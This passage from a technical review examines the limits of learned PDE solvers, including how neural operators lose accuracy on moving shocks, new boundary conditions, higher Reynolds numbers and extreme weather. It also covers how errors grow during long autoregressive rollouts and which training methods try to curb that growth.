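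*Iterative Refinement Neural Operators are Learned Fixed-Point Solvers* (2026) lists several remedies, including SpecBoost, which trains a second network on the first network's remaining error. These remedies help networks learn the short waves in the training data faster, but they cannot recover waves that the sampler omitted.

Mousavi, Lingsch and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning*, instead rescale unfamiliar waves into the range their network was trained on. They cut a function into patches, magnify each patch to a standard size, and compress it with a network trained on synthetic functions. In one example, a measure of how fast the function varies fell from 7.8 for the whole field to 2.5 for patches magnified threefold and 0.85 for patches magnified ninefold. The accuracy of the compression depended on that measure, not on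 the type of function. The measure plays much the same role as θ = kh did for stencils. Smaller patches improve the compressed description of a rough function, but a second network still has to learn from solutions how the equation maps one description to another.

### Moving jumps and fixed sets of functions

A DeepONet's output is a sum b₁t₁(y) + … + bₚtₚ(y), in which only the coefficients b depend on the input. *Nonlinear Reconstruction for Operator Learning of PDEs with Discontinuities* (Lanthaler, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) calls this linear reconstruction and proves that it is inefficient for jumps that move, such as moving shocks. This limitation remains even if the training data are unlimited and the test functions come from the same population.

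If a square wave alternates between 1 and −1 once per unit length and is equally likely to be at any position, the best fixed functions for approximating it are sines and cosines, starting with the longest wavelengths. Because the wave has jumps, its squared amplitudes fall like 1/k² with frequency k, so the mean squared error with p functions is at least about 0.4/p. A hundred functions leave a root-mean-square error of at least 6.4%, and reducing it tenfold takes ten thousand, however well the coefficients are chosen. Classical schemes have the same half-order limit on a fixed grid for a similar reason, since a grid with one value per cell is also a fixed set of functions.

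A single number, the position s, still describes the whole solution. An FNO can use this by producing the wave sin(2π(x − s)), which contains s in its phase, and applying a steep function such as tanh(100z) at every point. The result is nearly a square wave with its jumps in the right places. Lanthaler and colleagues prove that an FNO that keeps only waves of one period is enough, and that the size it needs grows with the square of the logarithm of the required accuracy. They also propose a shift-DeepONet, in which each function t moves and stretches according to the input.

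For Burgers' equation without viscosity, the initial condition is a sine wave with a random phase. This input is very smooth, but the solution has a shock by the time it is measured, so smooth inputs can produce rough outputs. The table shows median relative errors on test functions drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

| Problem | DeepONet | Shift-DeepONet | FNO |
|---|---|---|---|
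| Advection of square waves | 7.95% | 2.76% | 0.71% |
| Burgers' equation, no viscosity | 28.5% | 7.83% | 1.57% |
| Gas in a shock tube | 4.22% | 2.76% | 1.56% |
| Two-dimensional gas with four starting states | 0.89% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The FNO's advantage was largest for Burgers' equation, where random smooth profiles develop many shocks. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so these tests do not show how well the FNO would handle shocks after training on smooth solutions.

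### Pretrained networks on shocks and cracks

Training on many different equations might widen the range of the training data enough to cover such cases. Large networks trained in this way are called PDE foundation models, and users adapt them to a new problem by training them further on a smaller set of solutions. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (Rautela, Most and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, POSEIDON and MORPH, both originally trained mostly on fluid flows.

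The first new problem was an explosion that drives a shock through layers of metal and plastic, with 5,293 simulations. The second was the spread of cracks in tungsten, with about 200,000. The networks had to predict the final state directly from the first. After further training on 80% of the simulations, the mean squared errors on normalised test data were:

| Problem | MORPH | POSEIDON |
|---|---|---|
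| Shock through layers | 0.054 | 0.139 |
| Cracks in tungsten | 0.041 | 0.037 |

If the normalised fields have a variance of about 1, these figures correspond to typical errors of 19% to 37% of a field's normal variation. Both networks got the broad outline right. In the fracture problem, the remaining errors were mostly at crack tips, along thin branches and where cracks meet, which is where an engineer would look first. POSEIDON probably did worse on the shock problem partly because it had to work on a 128 × 128 grid and interpolate back to the simulations' 1,120 × 400 points, while MORPH used the original grid.

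To measure what pretraining contributed, Rautela and colleagues also trained the same networks from random starting weights. At best, pretraining roughly halved the squared error, a smaller gain than earlier studies reported on other problems. The gain shrank as they added more simulations. On cracks, pretraining made MORPH worse at every data size they tried, from 4,000 to 64,000 simulations. On the shock problem, a MORPH network with no earlier training on fluids beat the pretrained POSEIDON at every data size.

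## How much accuracy is lost when parameters, boundaries or regime change?

In a classical solver, viscosity is a number in the formulas. An engineer who lowers it runs the same program on a finer grid to capture the finer detail expected in the solution. In a learned solver, viscosity is at most one more input to the network, and training determines the network's response to it only over the range of values in the data. Changes in boundary conditions pose the same problem, as do changes of regime, such as from smooth to turbulent flow. In 2026, several groups measured how much accuracy learned solvers lose under such changes.

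### A stress test on five equations

Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, trained 750 networks. They were FNOs, DeepONets and CNOs for each of five equations, with fifty runs per combination from different random starting weights. Three of the equations were Poisson's, Navier–Stokes and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. The others were the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which describes light pulses in an optical fibre, and the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the price of a financial option. Shikhman then changed the conditions without any further training and computed a degradation factor,

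D = (worst error under the change) / (error on ordinary test data).

The table gives the average factors for changes in the equation or its boundary data.

| Change | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger, stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Poisson, coefficients outside the training range | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Poisson, new boundary conditions | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Navier–Stokes, lower viscosity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
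| Black–Scholes, higher volatility | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Black–Scholes, new kinds of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |

An option's payoff is the amount it pays on its expiry date, as a function of the share price. The Black–Scholes equation is solved backwards from that date, so changing the payoff is equivalent to changing the initial condition.

On ordinary test data, the FNO had the lowest error for all five equations. Yet it lost the most accuracy on Poisson's equation, while the CNO, which had the highest ordinary error there, hardly changed. On Black–Scholes, the DeepONet had the highest ordinary error but lost the least accuracy. Part of this reversal arises because the degradation factor divides the error under the shift by the ordinary error. A network whose error rises from 1% to 5% has a factor of 5, and one whose error rises from 20% to 22% has a factor of 1.1, but the first is still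 the better choice. The factor shows how much a user would underestimate the error by relying on ordinary test data, but choosing between networks requires the absolute error under the shift.

The most damaging change depended on the equation. On Poisson's equation, a change of grid hurt the FNO most, raising its error 18-fold, followed by small perturbations of the input, which raised it 11-fold. On Navier–Stokes, all three networks kept their accuracy at lower viscosity, but their error roughly tripled when they ran for more steps than in training. Testing one equation under one kind of change therefore gives little guidance about other equations or changes. Results also varied between training runs of the same network. On new payoffs, the CNO's error rose by an average factor of 12.2 with a standard deviation of 7.8, so a single run could have shown either a mild or a severe loss of accuracy.

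### What training leaves undetermined

How much an FNO's error grows under new boundary conditions depends on how far the conditions move, and the growth can be much larger than the factor of 1.5. Shikhman (2026), in *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, found a factor of about six for the same equation and type of network.

The problem was −Δu = f on a square, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in the two directions. The boundary conditions prescribed u on two sides and its slope on the other two. An FNO received the source f and the boundary data on a 64 × 64 grid. Shikhman drew the boundary data from two populations of smooth random functions. In population A, values and slopes both averaged zero. In population B, the values averaged 0.6, and the slopes were larger and averaged 0.2. The source had the same distribution throughout. The table shows relative errors.

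| Training | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| On A | 7.8% | 48.9% |
| On B | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| On A, without boundary inputs | 99.9% | 100.1% |

Shikhman attributes the failure to non-identifiability, meaning that the training data do not determine a unique operator. The solution depends on both the source and the boundary data, and training minimises the average error over sampled pairs of the two. Two operators that agree on the training population therefore have the same loss, however much they differ on other boundary data.

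For example, if uₓₓ = 0 on an interval and u equals g at both ends, the solution is u = g everywhere on the interval. Suppose every g in the training data lies between −1 and 1. A network that always returns g has zero training error, and so does a network that returns g when g is at most 1 and returns 1 otherwise. For g = 1.6, the second network returns 1, which is 37.5% too small.

The argument applies to any input, including viscosity. Boundary conditions are easy to overlook because, as Shikhman points out, many benchmarks keep them fixed or vary them only slightly. A network can then do well on new sources and grids without being tested on new boundaries.

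The data alone do not determine the answer (non-identifiability), but a designer can supply some of the missing information. Poisson's equation contains only derivatives of u, so adding 0.6 to the prescribed boundary values, with the slopes unchanged, adds exactly 0.6 to the solution everywhere. A designer could build this property into a network by subtracting the average boundary value from the input and adding it back to the output. This would remove the difference in average boundary value between populations A and B, but not the difference in slopes.

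A network that isn't given the boundary data can do no better than return the average solution over all the boundary data that might accompany a given source. Shikhman checked this for one source by averaging the solutions for many random sets of boundary data, and the network's output closely matched the average. The error was still near 100%, the same as for predicting zero, presumably because most of each solution came from its boundary data and that part cancelled in the average.

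These results come from one equation and one random seed, and the reference solutions are doubtful. Shikhman computed them with a fixed number of Jacobi sweeps, 220 for the training data and 320 for the test data. On a 64 × 64 grid, each sweep reduces the longest-wavelength error by only about 0.03%, so over 90% of that error would remain after either number of sweeps unless the starting guess was very good. The networks may therefore have learned partly converged solutions. That would affect the exact percentages, but a sixfold loss in both directions is still strong evidence that the networks depended on the boundary data they were trained with.

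### A tenfold change in Reynolds number

Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, trained networks on simulations of a forced two-dimensional flow at a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at 10,000 and 100,000. Each network received ten frames of the flow and predicted the next ten, one at a time. Viscosity was not an input and was the same in every training simulation, so the networks had no examples of how a flow changes when viscosity falls.

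| Method | Error at 1,000 | Error at 10,000 | Error at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 1.1% | 46.7% | 63.1% |
| U-Net | 3.0% | 34.7% | 58.9% |
| Look-up in the training simulations | – | 38.3% | 65.7% |
| Predicting no change | – | 61.1% | 64.9% |

A U-Net applies small local filters on a series of coarser and coarser grids, with direct connections that carry fine detail past the coarse grids. The look-up method has no trained forecasting step. A network compresses the current state to 64 numbers, and the program finds the most similar state in the training simulations and adds the change that followed it. The look-up method was more accurate than the FNO at 10,000. At 100,000, none of the methods was much better than predicting no change.

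When Shi trained one U-Net at a Reynolds number of 1,000 for 50 passes through the data instead of 10, its error at that Reynolds number fell from 3.3% to 1.5%, but its error at 10,000 stayed at 33.9%.

The look-up method evidently kept some accuracy because the large-scale motion is similar at the two Reynolds numbers, although the flow at 10,000 changes faster. In a diagnostic run, Shi gave the method the true state at each step so that its errors could not accumulate. The borrowed changes then pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the true changes, but averaged only 41% of their size.

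Shi attributes the U-Net's advantage to its local filters combined with information from several scales. Local filters alone were not enough, since a local convolutional network without the direct connections had an error of 48.8% at 10,000, slightly worse than the FNO. The comparison is not tightly controlled, because the U-Net had about 17 times as many weights as the FNO, and Shi estimates that its training settings contributed about three percentage points. Shi limits the conclusions to this one benchmark.

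A classical solver that resolves every eddy also needs more computation at a higher Reynolds number. In two dimensions, the smallest eddies shrink by a factor of about 3.2 when the Reynolds number rises tenfold, so the solver needs about 32 times as much computation, including the shorter time steps, to stay as accurate.

Smaller changes in Reynolds number can reduce accuracy much less. *Fourier neural operator for large eddy simulation of compressible Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence* (2024) describes an FNO for the mixing that occurs when a heavy fluid lies on top of a light one. Trained at a Reynolds number of 10,000, the FNO still gave reasonably accurate predictions at 30,000, and better ones than a conventional model of the small eddies. However, the data contained only the large eddies, and one of the main tests compared the strength of the turbulence at mid-height over time. A forecast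 can do well on that test even if its eddies are in the wrong places, whereas Shi's error measure compares the flow point by point.

In the stress test of 750 networks, the factors in the viscosity row are close to 1, but the set-up also differed from Shi's. The networks in that row received the viscosity as an input and trained on a range of values.

### Pretraining on many equations

PDE foundation models are trained broadly, so any particular change might be less unfamiliar to them. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested five: DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and POSEIDON. For each, they compared a network trained from random weights with three sizes of pretrained network. They made 60,000 measurements across eight equations, three mixtures of training data, 25 test conditions and five forecast lengths.

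The test conditions form a five-by-five grid that varies the complexity of the initial state and the time between successive frames. The time interval determines how much the solution changes between frames. The training data cover only three cells on the diagonal, where simple initial states are paired with short intervals and complex ones with long intervals. The table shows the results for the balanced training mixture.

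| Test condition | Average relative error | Average ratio to the error in the trained cells |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cells | 0.225 | 1.0 |
| New combinations within the trained ranges | 0.282 | 2.6 |
| Initial states outside the range | 0.287 | 2.6 |
| Time intervals outside the range | 0.428 | 4.8 |
| Both outside | 0.419 | 4.8 |

The average ratio reached 7 to 8 in the hardest cells, and about 9 for the wave equation at time intervals outside the range. New combinations of familiar conditions also raised the error. Complexity and time interval rise together in the training data, so the networks could not learn their effects separately, another case of non-identifiability.

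The average error less than doubles at unfamiliar time intervals, but the average ratio of new to old error is nearly five. The large ratios come mainly from equations on which the networks were already very accurate. For example, if a shift raises the error from 0.01 to 0.08 on an easy equation and from 0.44 to 0.48 on a hard one, the ratios are 8 and 1.1, with an average of 4.5, but the average error rises by only a quarter. The median ratio was 1.9, so the typical increase was much smaller than the average ratio.

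Pretraining did not reliably reduce the error. Chu and colleagues compared networks of the same size with pretrained and untrained starting weights, for every combination of the five models and eight equations. The pretrained network was worse in 15 of the 40 comparisons, and pretraining raised the error by 2.3% on average. The effect varied widely between equations. For POSEIDON, pretraining cut the error by 38% on decaying turbulence but tripled it on the Fisher–KPP equation, a model of a spreading population. Larger pretrained networks usually did better, but a quarter of the medium and large ones were worse than the small one. Rautela and colleagues had also found that pretraining sometimes helped and sometimes hurt on shocks and cracks.

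Training on a mixture with more complex cases, instead of mostly simple ones, lowered the error at unfamiliar time intervals only slightly, from 0.436 to 0.424.

### Extrapolation with the form of the equation built in

Other groups report much smaller losses. Their networks usually contain some knowledge of how the equation depends on whatever changes.

In the Navier–Stokes equations, the viscosity ν multiplies one term and appears nowhere else. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PDE-JEPA*, build this form into their network. An encoder first compresses each frame into a set of numbers q. A second network then supplies the rate of change

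dq/dt = C(q) + r(ν) D(q),

where C and D are learned functions and r(ν) is the viscosity after a fixed rescaling. A Runge–Kutta method advances q in time. In a general network, the response to ν can bend in any direction outside the training range. Here it is a straight line for each state q, so data at two viscosities are in principle enough to determine it for that state.

The sizes of the shifts matter as much as the errors:

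| Equation and parameter | Training range | Test range | Error in range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers–KdV type, strength of nonlinear transport | 0 to 1 | 1.07 to 1.76 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Damped waves, wave speed | 100 to 500 | 500 to 550 | 11.4% | 15.7% |
| Gray–Scott reaction, feed rate | 0.023 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.0467 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Unforced 2D flow, viscosity | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 3.5% | 28.8% |

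The damping of the waves and a second rate in the Gray–Scott reaction were also outside their training ranges. Three of the four shifts are still mild. In the damped wave equation, a 10% higher speed is equivalent to running the waves 10% longer with slightly weaker damping. In the Burgers–KdV equation, multiplying the transport strength by 1.76 is equivalent to making the starting waves 76% taller.

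The unforced flow was tested on a much larger change, with viscosities at least ten times below the training range, and the error rose eightfold. This was still the best result among the methods Tan and colleagues compared. The straight-line form helps with the dependence on ν, but a flow with little viscosity develops fine structures that do not occur in the training data, and nothing constrains C and D on those structures.

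An ablation supports the claim that the form of the equation helps. Replacing the structured network with an ordinary one, while keeping the same encoder, raised the error outside the training range from 28.8% to 39.7% for the unforced flow and from 15.7% to 32.1% for the waves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable PDE Dynamics Forecasting via Physics-Guided Invariant Learning*, follow a similar idea. They assign separate networks to the operators in an equation, on the principle that the operators and the way they combine stay the same when the parameters change.

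### Solving part of the equation for each new case

NOVA, a method by Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, uses the equation again at test time. They train a convolutional network on a set of solutions, then discard its last layer. For each new problem, the remaining layers produce a set of functions on the grid, and the output is a weighted combination of these. The program chooses the weights θ that minimise

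|Aθ − b|² + λ|θ|²,

where Aθ − b measures how far the output violates the equation, the boundary conditions and the initial conditions, and the second term keeps the weights small. This is a least-squares problem with a direct solution, so it needs neither new data nor further training. Numerical analysts will recognise a classical technique, in which a program fits the coefficients of known functions to an equation. The difference is that the functions come from a network.

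Wei and colleagues ranked 200 network designs by their accuracy after the last layer had adapted to new cases. The best designs did not have the lowest training loss.

Tests of NOVA covered several kinds of shift. For a pair of reacting and diffusing chemicals, the training runs started from random noise and the test runs from geometric patterns. NOVA's root-mean-square error rose from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of an FNO and a U-Net grew by orders of magnitude. For steady flow through small channels, the training shapes had one to three inlets and the test shapes had four. For a nonlinear heat equation, the source term took a new form. NOVA was also far more accurate than a U-Net trained on data alone in the channel and heat tests.

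The comparison favors NOVA, because NOVA uses the governing equation for every new case and its competitors do not. It is still good evidence that the equation can replace missing data. NOVA's accuracy depends on whether the network's functions can represent the new solution, which training on the old cases does not guarantee. However, a user can detect a poor fit by computing how far the solution is from satisfying the equation. This advantage disappears when the equation is uncertain, as in turbulence with an approximate model of the small eddies.

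### New shapes

A hole in a metal plate changes the domain abruptly. A classical finite-element program handles this because it applies the same calculation to every small element and then assembles the results, so the hole changes only which elements are present. *Discrete Solution Operator Learning for Geometry-Dependent PDEs* (Bai, Sharif Khodaei and colleagues, 2026) presents DiSOL, a network that imitates this procedure in three stages. The first computes local contributions from the shape, boundary conditions and sources near each grid point, the second combines these over several grid scales, and the third produces the solution.

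The learned solver DiSOL was trained for Poisson's equation on smooth shapes without holes, then tested on shapes with holes and sharp corners, boundary conditions that switch on and off along the edge, and sources that vary more rapidly. Its predictions stayed close to the reference, while a DeepONet of similar size got even the overall pattern wrong. The results were similar for steady transport with diffusion and for the stretching of elastic plates. For heat conduction, DiSOL also predicted temperatures at 30 to 50 seconds after training on the first 20 seconds.

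Local rules explain only part of this success, because in Poisson's equation the solution at each point depends on the whole boundary. The stage that combines information over long distances therefore also has to work on shapes that never occur in training. Bai and colleagues divide each solution by its largest value before training and testing, so their errors measure the pattern of the solution but not its size, which has to be predicted separately. They tested mainly on the training grid and report local artefacts in some elasticity problems.

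*Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (Nguyen and Sandfeld, 2026) gives further evidence for local structure, though under a milder shift in which only the initial conditions changed and the equation and its parameters stayed fixed. After training on only about 20 simulations, a U-Net reproduced the qualitative behaviour of unfamiliar cases. On ordinary test runs, it matched or beat several more complex networks.

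### Weather and climate

Weather forecasting provides tests on real data. Most AI weather models are emulators trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a conventional model. A storm or heatwave stronger than any in that record therefore tests these models outside their training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, an emulator related to the Fourier neural operator, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on the complete record and another on the record without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. The two were similarly accurate on global weather, but the version trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. When the group removed strong storms from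 only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill on Category 5 storms there. It could generalize from intense storms in other oceans, but could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. The European weather centre's conventional high-resolution model had smaller errors on these events than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all forecast lengths, although AI models beat it on many standard benchmarks. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

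A warmer climate shifts the whole distribution of atmospheric states. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) describes NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale air motion with conventional numerical methods and uses networks for processes such as cloud formation. The equations hold in any climate, but the networks were trained only on recent decades. The group tested the model with sea surfaces warmer than in the training data. The simulated atmosphere responded broadly as expected to 1 or 2 degrees of warming, but not to 4 degrees. They state that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

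Despite these limits, forecasters use learned models for current weather. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares that model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storm tracks better, by up to 30% at five days, and storm strength about as well. Sun's and Zhang's groups tested models from 2022 and 2023, so the losses on extreme events may be smaller now. A season's average scores cannot show whether they are, because few storms in any season are stronger than everything in the training record.

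## Why do small errors grow when a learned solver is run for many steps?

A weather emulator's own output can take it outside its training data, just as an unusual storm can. To forecast more than one step ahead, the emulator takes each output as its next input, a process called a rollout. In ordinary training, every input is an exact state from a reference simulation, but in a rollout, every input after the first contains the network's earlier errors. The training set has no such states. Training never removes all of the error, so even one step turns the distribution of true states into a slightly wrong one. In *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022) described this as a distribution shift that the solver itself causes.

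### The error recursion

Let uₙ be the true state at step n and ûₙ the computed one. Let F be the true one-step map and N the network. Adding and subtracting N(uₙ) gives

ûₙ₊₁ − uₙ₊₁ = [N(ûₙ) − N(uₙ)] + [N(uₙ) − F(uₙ)].

The second bracket is the one-step error, which training minimises. Call its largest size ε. The first bracket is the difference between the network's responses to two nearby inputs. If the network never enlarges such a difference by more than a factor L, the error eₙ satisfies

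eₙ₊₁ ≤ L eₙ + ε,

and for an exact starting state this adds up to eₙ ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), or nε if L = 1. The table gives the bound after 1,000 steps.

| L | Multiple of ε | Error if ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 632 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1.001 | 1,717 | 17% |
| 1.01 | 2.1 million | 21,000% |

Halving ε halves every entry, while lowering L from 1.01 to 1 divides the bound by about two thousand. In the last row, the error in a real run would either blow up or level off at the typical difference between two unrelated states. *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) cites the Lⁿ term as a reason to avoid rollouts altogether.

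Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, split the error differently, by adding and subtracting F(ûₙ). In this split, the amplification comes from the PDE, so no training can remove it, and the network's one-step error is the error at the states it actually reaches. They measured this one-step error by running a classical solver for one step from every predicted state. They used a two-dimensional turbulent flow with sinusoidal forcing, with 48 starting states and 256 slightly perturbed copies of each.

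Their FNO had the lowest rollout error of any solver over the first 100 steps. After step 140, it blew up for some copies of 3 of the 48 starting states. In the worst case, 50 of the 256 copies blew up. Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 runs had almost the same rollout errors as the runs that did not blow up, but their one-step errors were consistently larger. The true dynamics can shrink an existing error for a while, and a new error can partly cancel an old one, so low error over 100 steps is weak evidence of low error at step 150. Shikhman found a similar mismatch in a stress test on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation, where the FNO was the most accurate network on ordinary test data but lost the most accuracy in rollouts.

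### Short waves and the one-step loss

In a linear scheme with constant coefficients, each wave evolves separately, and one step multiplies its error by von Neumann's factor g(θ), so L is the largest value of |g(θ)| over all waves. The one-step loss is a sum over waves of S|g − G|², where G is the true factor and S is the wave's mean squared amplitude in the training data. The loss therefore hardly depends on g for waves with tiny S.

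Suppose the shortest wave has a millionth of the amplitude of the main wave, and the fitted scheme multiplies it by 1.1 per step when the true factor is 1. This adds about 10⁻¹⁴ to the relative squared loss, which is too small to affect the optimiser. After 145 steps, however, the short wave is as large as the main one. This is one way a simulation can be unstable despite a low training loss, as Bar-Sinai and colleagues found.

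Reeger (2026), in *Observations on Recurrent Loss in the Neural Network Model*, tested how the training spectrum affects fixed stencils for advection with diffusion. The training solutions were random sums of waves whose amplitudes fell like 1/ηᵖ, where η is the number of periods across the domain. With p = 8 and 101 grid points, the shortest waves have about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the amplitude of the longest. Smoother data (larger p) gave fewer stable stencils. In one group of settings, p = 2 gave a single stable stencil, while p = 0, which makes all waves equally strong, gave stable stencils for all but one combination of training steps and sample size. The stencils fitted to rough data were less accurate, because the fit had to use its few coefficients to control the short waves.

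A network has no fixed factors g(θ), but its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input state, has eigenvalues that play the same role for small errors around that state. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, computed the Jacobian for 29 networks trained on the KS equation. Two of them output the next state directly, and their largest eigenvalues were 1.049 and 1.062. The other 27 learned the rate of change and passed it to a time integrator, and the representative ones had a largest eigenvalue of 1.0002.

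The time step was 0.001, so the emulators' eigenvalues correspond to growth rates of 48 and 60 per unit time. The integrated networks' growth rates stayed below 0.34, and the equation's own chaotic growth rate is about 0.1. The emulators' errors reached their maximum within tens to a few hundred steps, while the integrated networks' errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in the row for L = 1.

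The tiny time step helps to explain the contrast. An integrated network outputs u plus Δt times something, so its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix even if it has learned the wrong dynamics, as Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge. The KS equation damps the shortest waves on their grid to almost nothing within one step. An explicit Euler step with the correct damping rate would multiply these waves by about −1,070 and blow up at once. The networks leave them almost unchanged, so they are stable partly because they have failed to learn the damping. Errors in the short waves persist, and some of the networks drifted away over 100,000 steps. A largest eigenvalue near 1 is therefore not enough unless ε is also small. The identity argument also doesn't apply to long time steps, which give emulators much of their speed.

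Ainslie and colleagues also added a loss term that multiplies the one-step error by the Jacobian, which penalises errors that the next step would amplify. With the Euler integrator, this lowered the growth of rollout error over the first 100 steps from the number of steps to the power 0.956 to the power 0.916, or about 17% less growth. With Runge–Kutta, the exponent fell from 0.998 to 0.965. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) trains on the solution's sensitivities, meaning its derivatives with respect to the inputs, as well as its values. On a turbulence benchmark, this cut an FNO's final rollout error from 0.276 to 0.086.

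### One trajectory or long-run statistics

In a chaotic system, even a perfect solver amplifies errors. If a small error grows like exp(σt), it reaches a given tolerance after a time ln(tolerance/error)/σ. With σ = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the initial error delays this by only 23 time units, so no solver can follow one trajectory indefinitely.

Even when a solver can no longer predict the exact state of a flow, it can still get the long-run statistics right, such as the average energy at each wavelength or the frequency of strong vortices. Training for low error at long times can make these statistics worse, because it favours solutions that are too smooth. Once a trajectory is unpredictable, a forecast that returns some other realistic state has a mean squared error of 2V, where V is the variance of the states. A forecast that returns the average state has an error of only V, even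 though it contains no vortices.

### Training on the solver's own output

Multi-step training, which Kochkov, Um and their colleagues used, is the most direct remedy for rollout shift. It needs more memory as the run gets longer, because the optimiser has to store every intermediate state.

Brandstetter and colleagues proposed the pushforward trick, a version that needs less computation. The program takes two steps but traces derivatives only through the second, so the first just supplies an input with realistic errors. They also used temporal bundling, in which the network outputs several time steps at once. At 25 steps per call, for example, 1,000 steps take 40 calls.

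Their main test was Burgers' equation without viscosity. On 100 grid points, an FNO trained with both techniques had an accumulated error of 0.54, compared with 11.93 for an FNO trained with the usual unrolling. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two techniques, but a second test did. It recorded how long each run lasted before its average error exceeded 10% of the solution's maximum. Networks trained with the pushforward trick lasted far longer than those trained without it. Adding random noise to the inputs instead, another common remedy, was worse than doing nothing.

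A short calculation shows why noise can stabilise a solver and still make it less accurate. Suppose the true step multiplies a wave by G, the wave has mean squared amplitude S in the training data, and we add noise of mean squared amplitude D to the input but not to the target. The best linear fit multiplies the wave by

G · S/(S + D).

Where the noise is a hundred times stronger than the wave, the fitted factor is about a hundredth of the true one. The noise therefore damps weak short waves that might otherwise have grown, but it also removes them from the solution. Strong waves are damped too. If D is 1% of S, a wave that should keep its height loses 1% per step and 63% in a hundred steps. A nonlinear network can do better by detecting which inputs are noisy, but it still tends to damp waves.

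Training over several steps has a related flaw in chaotic systems. Li and colleagues point out that it teaches the solver to bring a displaced state back towards the original trajectory, although the displaced state's true continuation may lead elsewhere. They measured the effect of this kind of pull in DPOT, an emulator normally trained on noisy inputs. The noise lowered the rollout error for a single trajectory but kept 256 nearby runs closer together than under the true dynamics, so the range of possible outcomes was too narrow. Most of the other solvers also squeezed the runs together over the first 32 steps.

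*BubbleML* (2023) reports that pushforward training did not work on boiling flows when used in every training iteration, so the probability of using it had to rise gradually. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) combined two-step pushforward training with networks that obey symmetries and conservation laws. On decaying turbulence, the most constrained network had a much lower error than the less constrained ones, but its correlation with the reference improved less clearly.

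Reeger ran the broadest test of multi-step training, covering 36,450 combinations of settings. Each run started from the central difference and adjusted its coefficients to reduce the error over several steps of an Adams–Bashforth method, a classical integrator that reuses earlier rates of change. Reeger could then compute every wave's growth exactly. With no diffusion, the central difference combined with the two-step Adams–Bashforth method is unstable for any time step size. Training over seven steps found a stable stencil that kept the error well below 0.1 up to time 20 for a smooth bump of height 0.37.

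That success was hard to repeat. None of the other settings shown alongside it, including training over nine steps, gave a stable stencil. In another group, the only stable stencil came from training on a single step. Training over more steps usually delayed the start of exponential growth, but it did not reliably produce a stable scheme, and neither did more data or more optimiser iterations. Requiring the stencil to be exact for polynomials made stable results even rarer. This unpredictability is a serious concern for larger networks, because it appeared in small linear problems where every eigenvalue is known. *Mosaic* likewise found no consistent benefit from training corrections over multiple steps.

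### Refining the small amplitudes

*PDE-Refiner* (Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, 2023) addresses the neglect of weak waves. The network first predicts the next state. The program then adds a little noise to this prediction, and the network estimates the noise so that the program can subtract it. This repeats several times with ever weaker noise, as in the diffusion models that generate images. The noise hides the parts of the state that are weaker than it, so the network has to reconstruct them. Each repetition has its own loss at its own noise level, so even a wave with a thousandth of the main amplitude noticeably affects training.

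Rollouts on the KS equation stayed accurate for up to 30% longer. If an initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance and grows exponentially, 30% more time is equivalent to making that error about eight times smaller. The method evaluates the network once for the prediction and once for each refinement. Lippe, Veeling and colleagues report in *Modeling Accurate Long Rollouts with Temporal Neural PDE Solvers* that it took 16 seconds on a two-dimensional turbulent flow, compared with 4 seconds for a one-step network, 20 seconds for a solver that combines a network with classical numerics, and 31 minutes for the classical solver.

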